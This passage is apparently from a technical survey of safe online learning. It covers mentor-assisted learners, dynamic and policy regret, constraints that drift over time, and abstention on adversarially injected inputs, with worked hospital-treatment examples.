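Finally, the designer has to know the length of the run. Plaut and colleagues write that standard doubling tricks remove this requirement. These tricks guess a length and restart the algorithm with double the guess whenever the run outlasts it. This works for ordinary sublinear regret, but it can't preserve a subconstant total. A learner that doesn't know the length behaves the same way in its first thousand rounds whether the run lasts a thousand rounds or a billion, and any risk it takes in those rounds stays in the total. A cautious first guess would mostly fix this. If the learner in the example starts with settings for a trillion rounds, each later phase adds less risk than the one before, and the total stays below 4% however long the run lasts, but the learner may have to ask in nearly every round at first.

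### Experiments and extensions

Neither paper reports an experiment, so they don't show how often the learner would ask on real data or how much an imperfect detector would hurt. The 2025 slides list reinforcement learning and large language models as future applications. Liaw and Plaut's simulations come closest to a test, but their learner abstains instead of asking.

Plaut and colleagues also want a learner to benefit from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic. For example, someone who survives serious food poisoning will probably be more careful with food afterwards. Their current algorithm can't do this because it learns only from the mentor's answers.

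## Environments that change

The mentor theorems let patients arrive in any order, even the worst possible one. But they assume that the doctor would treat the same patient in the same way on the first day and on the last. Other guarantees hold other parts of the world fixed, so a guarantee can survive one kind of change and fail under another. A hospital might face four kinds:

| What changes | Example | What still holds |
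|---|---|---|
| Only the inputs | Patients get older, but the right treatment for each stays the same | Mentor theorems and regret bounds |
| Losses | An antibiotic slowly stops working | Regret bounds, but only against a single fixed policy |
| Safety limits | A new supplier's drug is stronger, so the old maximum dose is too high | Bounds on total violation, but not safety in every round |
| The environment's response to the learner | Bacteria become resistant because the hospital prescribes so much of the antibiotic | Guarantees that let the comparison policy follow its own path |

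A clean test record guarantees nothing under any of these changes, and adaptive conformal inference still controls only the average error rate.

### Why the mentor must not change

A learner with a mentor copies old answers. This works for any sequence of inputs as long as old answers stay correct.

Plaut and colleagues also let the risks vary from round to round, since the learner never observes them and the proof treats each round separately. But a fixed mentor policy and local generalization limit this variation. Suppose the doctor gives drug A to one patient and drug B to a very similar one. For each patient, the two drugs must then be about equally safe in every round, so A can't become deadly while B stays safe. An epidemic may make both drugs more dangerous, but this hurts the doctor's results as much as the learner's and leaves regret unchanged.

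Suppose A becomes deadly and the doctor stops using it. In the earlier example with a million rounds, the learner asks at random in about one round out of 32, so it has only a 3% chance of asking about the first patient affected. Even if it does ask, the old case stays on file, and the check for unfamiliar inputs keeps accepting A for similar patients.

Adding the date to the input would make old cases unfamiliar after a while, but the extra dimension would also require more queries. With one other measurement and a million rounds, the share of rounds with a query would rise from about 3% to 10%, ignoring constants. Adding the date would also help only with gradual change, because local generalization would then require today's choice to be nearly as safe tomorrow.

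### Dynamic regret

Suppose antibiotic A works for the first half of a million rounds and B for the second half. Either one alone fails in 500,000 rounds, so a learner that always prescribes A has zero regret. Dynamic regret instead compares the learner with the best action in each round:

dynamic regret = (sum of the learner's losses) − (sum of the smallest possible loss in each round)

By this measure, the learner's regret is 500,000.

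If the better antibiotic changes at random in every round, no learner can keep dynamic regret low. Useful bounds therefore depend on how much the losses change. The usual measure is the total variation V, the sum over all rounds of the largest change in any action's loss since the previous round. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) points out that the same V can describe a slow drift or a few sudden shocks. For example, V = 1 whether an antibiotic's loss rises from 0 to 1 in a single round or steadily over the whole run.

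One simple strategy is to restart an ordinary bandit algorithm every B rounds. Ignoring constants, each block adds √B to the regret, or T/√B over the whole run. The best fixed action in a block may also fall behind the best action in each round, which adds about BV in total. The two costs are equal when B = (T/V)^(2/3), and dynamic regret is then of order

V^(1/3) T^(2/3)

With V = 1 and a million rounds, this means restarting every 10,000 rounds and losing about 1% of the total. With V = 1,000, the loss is about 10%.

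The bound can be smaller if the best action rarely changes. *Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026) gives an algorithm whose dynamic regret, ignoring logarithmic factors, is at most of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3) or √(PT), whichever is smaller. The path length P measures how far the best choice moves, and each complete switch from one action to another adds 2. In the example with two antibiotics, √(PT) is only about 1,400. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better in general.

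This algorithm needs V and P in advance to achieve that rate. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) reaches a rate of V^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T for continuous actions without needing V in advance. For K actions, the best of which changes S times, *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) reaches a rate of √(KT(S + 1)) without needing S in advance.

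A bandit learner also has to keep checking actions it isn't using, since they may have improved. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, shows that this checking hurts performance even when observations contain no noise. In that case, with K actions and T rounds, not knowing how much change to expect can make a learner's performance worse by a factor of order (T/K)^(1/4), which is about 18 for ten actions and a million rounds. The checks are also a safety problem, because an unused action may have become deadly.

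All these bounds grow with T and hold only if the loss per round is capped. Si Salem notes that without a cap, an adversary could force an arbitrarily large loss in the first round.

### Safety limits that drift

Mannor and colleagues proved that a learner facing constraints that change arbitrarily can't match the best policy that meets them on average. Work on constrained decision processes, where actions also change the state, therefore limits either how the environment can change or which policies the learner is compared with.

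The strongest safety guarantee comes from holding the constraints fixed. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (2026) let an adversary choose new losses in every episode, but the costs that count towards the safety limit always come from the same distribution. The learner starts with a baseline policy known to be safe. With high probability, the learner's expected cost then stays within the limit in every episode.

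To try a new policy, the learner tosses a biased coin and runs either the baseline or the new policy for the whole episode. Suppose the cost limit is 10, the baseline has a cost of 9.9, and the new policy might have a cost as high as 11.9. The learner must then run the baseline in 95% of episodes. If the baseline's cost were only 8, 49% would be enough. The algorithm therefore first searches for a baseline with a lower cost, while staying within the limit.

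Let d be the margin of the original baseline and ρ the largest margin that any policy has. The regret is of order

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ)

apart from logarithms and other factors, and Zuo and Stradi prove that this dependence on T, d and ρ is optimal. In the example, d is 0.1 and ρ is 2 if no policy costs less than 8. For a million episodes, the formula gives 505, compared with 10,000 for a learner that keeps its original baseline.

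But only the *expected* cost is safe. When the coin selects the new policy, that episode's cost may be well above the limit.

If the constraints change too, most guarantees cover only the total violation. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) allows arbitrary constraints but compares the learner only with policies that are safe in every episode. The learner also sees the full constraint after each episode.

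*Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) uses the more demanding comparison with policies that are safe on average. Its bounds grow with C, which measures how far the actual rewards and constraints are from their best fixed approximation, summed over all episodes. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) covers bandits without states, and its C measures only changes in the constraints.

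| Result | What may change | Regret | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and Stradi | Losses, arbitrarily | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) | Expected cost within the limit in every episode |
| Zhu and colleagues | Constraints, arbitrarily | √T | Total violation of order √T |
| Stradi and colleagues (2024) | Rewards and constraints | √T + C | Total violation of order √T + C |
| Stradi and colleagues (2026), full feedback | Losses arbitrarily, and constraints | √T + C | Total violation of order √T + C |

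In the last three rows, safe episodes don't offset violations.

Bounds based on C are more useful for brief disturbances than for lasting drift. If one action's cost rises steadily by 0.5 over a million rounds, its total variation is only 0.5. But the best fixed approximation is off by an average of 0.125 per round, so C is 125,000 and the bounds allow violations to grow in proportion to T.

Another paper from October 2026, *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, extends the case of changing losses and fixed constraint distributions to very large state spaces. It improves the rate for computationally efficient algorithms from T^(3/4) to √T.

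### When a safe action turns fatal

Unless there is some limit on how the environment can change, no amount of past data can guarantee that the next round is safe. Suppose a hospital has used drugs A and B for a million rounds without a death. In the next round, one of them comes from a contaminated batch and is fatal. The fatal drug is A in one possible environment and B in the other, and the past data are the same in both.

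The two environments have produced exactly the same data so far, so the learner faces the same problem as in Heaven or Hell, only after a million uninformative rounds. In at least one of the two environments, the learner causes a death with probability at least 1/2, and this would still be true after a billion safe rounds.

If this happens k times, and a separate coin toss decides each time which drug is contaminated, the learner's average chance of surviving every change is 2^(−k), as with the row of forks in the earlier example. That is one in 1,024 for ten changes and about one in a million for twenty. For at least one pattern of contamination, the learner's chance is no higher than this average.

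A mentor who knows about the contamination helps only if the learner asks in the round when it occurs. If the learner asks at random in 3.4% of rounds, its chance of surviving ten changes rises only to about one in 730. If the contaminated rounds are also random, no schedule that asks equally often does better on average. A learner that asks in a share of rounds that goes to zero will almost certainly not be asking when a given change happens.

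The argument applies if even the fallback action can become dangerous without warning, but not if one action is certain to remain safe, since the learner could always take that action.

### Slow change and early warnings

If the learner knows a limit on how fast the environment changes, it can again stay safe in every round. Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, assume that the constraint function changes by at most δ per round at every action. After each round, the learner sees the whole function and picks the best action that would have met the latest constraint with a margin of at least δ. The constraint can't change by more than δ before the next round, so the action is still safe.

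This learner never violates a constraint. Its dynamic regret is of order √((V + δT)T), where V is the total variation of the losses and δ is the most the constraint limit can move per round. If the losses don't change, the regret is √δ per round, ignoring constants. A limit that moves by up to 0.0001 per round then lowers performance by about 1%, and one that moves by up to 0.01 lowers it by about 10%.

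The method requires a safe first action and, in every round, at least one action that satisfies the constraint by a fixed margin. It also assumes that the learner's actions don't affect later constraints. Hamoud and colleagues warn that a large, abrupt change may make it impossible to guarantee safety.

A learner that gets only noisy measurements of the actions it tries can use the version of SafeOpt in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024). The algorithm uses a known limit on how fast safety values can change to lower its safety estimates as measurements age. Suppose an option was at least 0.2 above the safety threshold when last measured, and values can fall by 0.03 per day. After six days without new information, the option leaves the safe set, because its value could be below the threshold by the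 next day.

The safe set can therefore shrink as well as grow. If it becomes empty, the algorithm stops, and the guarantee doesn't cover what happens next. A gas compressor can perhaps shut down at that point, but a patient still needs treatment.

Regular patterns can help too. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) considers constraints that repeat, like daily electricity demand, or switch only rarely, as during network maintenance.

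As with Sridharan and Yoo's method, all this is useful only if the limit applies to something the learner can measure without causing deaths.

Sudden changes require a warning that isn't itself a catastrophe, such as a failed quality test on a new batch. Plaut and colleagues mention that a learner may sometimes be able to detect "close calls", although their algorithm doesn't use them. Suppose a warning precedes a fraction s of the changes and gives the learner time to ask its mentor. The chance of surviving each change is then (1 + s)/2:

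| Changes with a warning | Chance of surviving ten changes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 50% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% |

So the warnings have to be very reliable. A few false alarms do less harm, since each costs only a question.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) tests LILAC+, a learner designed to anticipate changes in its environment. It becomes more cautious when staying safe would require it to adapt faster than its estimated limit. Under the strongest changes in the experiments, fixed safety constraints reduced violations but remained vulnerable. LILAC+ had the fewest violations, but it is not guaranteed to avoid them.

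### Policy regret

The changes described so far would have happened whatever the learner did. If the environment reacts to the learner, ordinary regret can be misleading. Once a hospital's overprescribing has made bacteria resistant to every antibiotic, its regret stops growing, like that of a learner in Hell, because no alternative would do better. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that a learner could achieve low regret by causing the environment to make every alternative look bad.

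They propose policy regret, which asks what would have happened if the learner had behaved differently from the start:

policy regret = (learner's total loss) − (total loss if it had taken the best fixed action in every round)

The second term uses the losses the environment would have produced in response to that fixed action. If the environment doesn't react, this is the same as ordinary regret.

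Arora and colleagues prove that no bandit learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret in every environment. With K actions, the learner takes some action y in the first round with probability at least 1/K. The environment sets every later loss to 1 if the first action was y and to 0 otherwise. Always taking any other action would have produced no losses, so expected policy regret over T rounds is at least (T − 1)/K. With ten actions and a million rounds, this lower bound is about 100,000, while ordinary regret is zero.

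The environment in this proof is a trap, but policy regret can also be high without one. Exp3 chooses actions with probabilities that depend only on its past observations, so an environment can compute the same probabilities and set each action's loss equal to its current probability. Exp3 ends up choosing evenly among all K actions and loses about 1/K per round. If a learner always took the same action, its average loss would go to zero.

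Policy regret can be sublinear if the environment has a limited memory, so that each loss depends only on the current action and the previous m. The learner groups rounds into batches, repeats one action throughout each batch, and gives an ordinary bandit algorithm the average loss. After the first m rounds of a batch, the environment responds as if the learner had always taken that action. With batches of length τ, longer than m, policy regret is at most

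τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

where R(J) is the ordinary algorithm's regret bound for J rounds against an adaptive adversary. The first term rises with τ because longer batches leave fewer chances to learn, and the second falls because the environment's memory distorts a smaller share of each batch. For Exp3, the best balance gives a rate of T^(2/3).

With ten actions and a million rounds, the bound is about 10% of T for a memory of one round, 22% for ten rounds and 48% for a hundred. For a memory of a thousand rounds, the bound exceeds T and so guarantees nothing. The learner also has to repeat a harmful action for a whole batch, about 135 rounds for a memory of ten, before it learns anything from that action.

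An environment with a trap has unlimited memory, so batches don't help. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee of high reward still holds in environments with traps, because the learner can ask a mentor before its first action. Like policy regret, this guarantee compares separate paths. The guarantees for several of the Bayesian learners also cover environments that react to the whole history, as long as the true environment is among the learner's theories.

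### Abstaining on suspicious inputs

An attacker who chooses inputs freely can defeat an ordinary learner even if the right action for each input never changes. In 2023, Surbhi Goel and colleagues proposed a model that allows such attacks, rather than ruling them out by assuming a smooth adversary, and lets the learner abstain.

Most inputs might be "clean", meaning drawn independently from one distribution. An adversary can insert any number of others, and the learner never finds out which is which. The right answer always comes from one fixed policy in a known class. For each input, the learner answers yes or no, or abstains. A wrong answer always counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts against the learner only on a clean input.

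Policies of the form "treat if the marker is above c" show why this helps. A learner never makes a mistake if it abstains whenever the answers so far don't determine the right one. Suppose it learns the right answer after every round. The tth clean input can be in doubt only if it is closer to the cutoff c than every earlier clean input on the same side. Since clean inputs arrive in random order, the probability of this is at most 2/t. Over a million clean inputs, the learner needlessly abstains at most about 29 times on average, however many inputs the adversary inserts.

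This rule fails for other classes. Suppose the right answer is "no" for every input except one hidden input. Every new input might be the exception, so the learner would abstain on all of them. It should instead always answer "no" and accept one mistake.

If the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs, it can handle every class with a finite VC dimension d. Goel and colleagues achieved this with at most order d² log T mistakes. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduce this to d log T. Let ρₖ be the probability that the policies still in play can produce every pattern of answers on k random clean inputs. The learner measures its remaining uncertainty by

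Θ = 1 + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + βᵈρ_d

where β is a number that the designer chooses. For each new input, the learner does the following:

1. Work out what Θ would become if the right answer were yes, and if it were no.
2. If both values are still large compared with the present Θ, abstain.
3. Otherwise, give the answer that would leave the larger Θ.

Each mistake removes at least a quarter of Θ, which starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ and never falls below 1. The learner therefore makes at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes, and it needlessly abstains at most 2T/β times on average. With d = 1 and both T and β equal to a million, the learner makes at most 48 mistakes and needlessly abstains at most twice on average.

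The problem is much harder when the distribution is unknown, because the learner can't tell which past inputs to learn from. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, February 2026) introduced AbstainBoost, the first algorithm for this setting that works for all classes with finite VC dimension. It trains learners on many selections of past inputs, at least one of which is entirely clean, and combines the learners. For any α between 0 and 1/3, it makes at most order T^(3α) mistakes and d² T^(1−α) (log T)^(5/3) needless abstentions. With α = 1/4, both grow roughly like T^(3/4). These bounds hold for adversaries that choose their inputs in advance. For some classes, including linear classifiers, similar bounds hold for adversaries that react to the learner.

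Yu and Blanchard also prove that the learner can't keep both mistakes and needless abstentions very low. For a certain class with a VC dimension of 1 and any α between 0 and 1, some adversary forces every learner to make, on average, at least T^α/32 mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 needless abstentions over T rounds. With a million rounds and α = 1/2, that is at least 31 mistakes or 500 needless abstentions.

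The case α = 0 matters most for safety. A learner that makes fewer than 1/32 of a mistake on average may have to abstain needlessly in at least half of all rounds. So if every mistake is fatal, avoiding catastrophe can require abstaining most of the time, which defeats the learner's purpose. Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem because local generalization keeps the harm from each mistake small.

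In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap for adversaries that choose their inputs in advance. Their algorithm makes at most order T^α mistakes and d T^(1−α) needless abstentions for every class with VC dimension d, and no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. Their algorithm doesn't have to guess which inputs are clean, but like the argument about cutoffs, it relies on clean inputs arriving in random order. A variant does almost as well even when the learner never sees the right answer after abstaining.

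Their bounds against adversaries that react are much weaker in practice. For linear classifiers with p features, the bound on mistakes contains an extra term of order p⁵ (log T)⁵. With two features and a million rounds, that term is about 16 million, ignoring constants.

All these results assume that one policy in the class is always right. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026), also from November, drops this assumption and lets the adversary choose any answers. The algorithm uses brackets, which are pairs of policies that enclose others. For example, the cutoffs 0.40 and 0.42 enclose every cutoff between them. A bracket answers when its two policies agree and abstains when they don't. In this example, it abstains only for markers between 0.40 and 0.42.

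The algorithm divides the run into blocks and abstains throughout the first. Before each later block, it builds a list of brackets that enclose every policy in the class and never abstain on the inputs seen so far. It then runs a version of Hedge on this list, lowering a bracket's weight for wrong answers but not for abstentions.

The algorithm makes at most order √(T^(1+α) log N) more mistakes than the best policy in the class, where N is the largest number of brackets it may need. The number of needless abstentions is of order T^(1−α), plus a smaller term that depends on the class. The guarantee also holds against adaptive adversaries and for classes as rich as neural networks with threshold units.

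For linear classifiers with two features, a million rounds and α = 1/3, this comes to about 54,000 extra mistakes and 10,000 needless abstentions, ignoring constants. If the best classifier is wrong in 5% of rounds, the learner may make about 104,000 mistakes in total.
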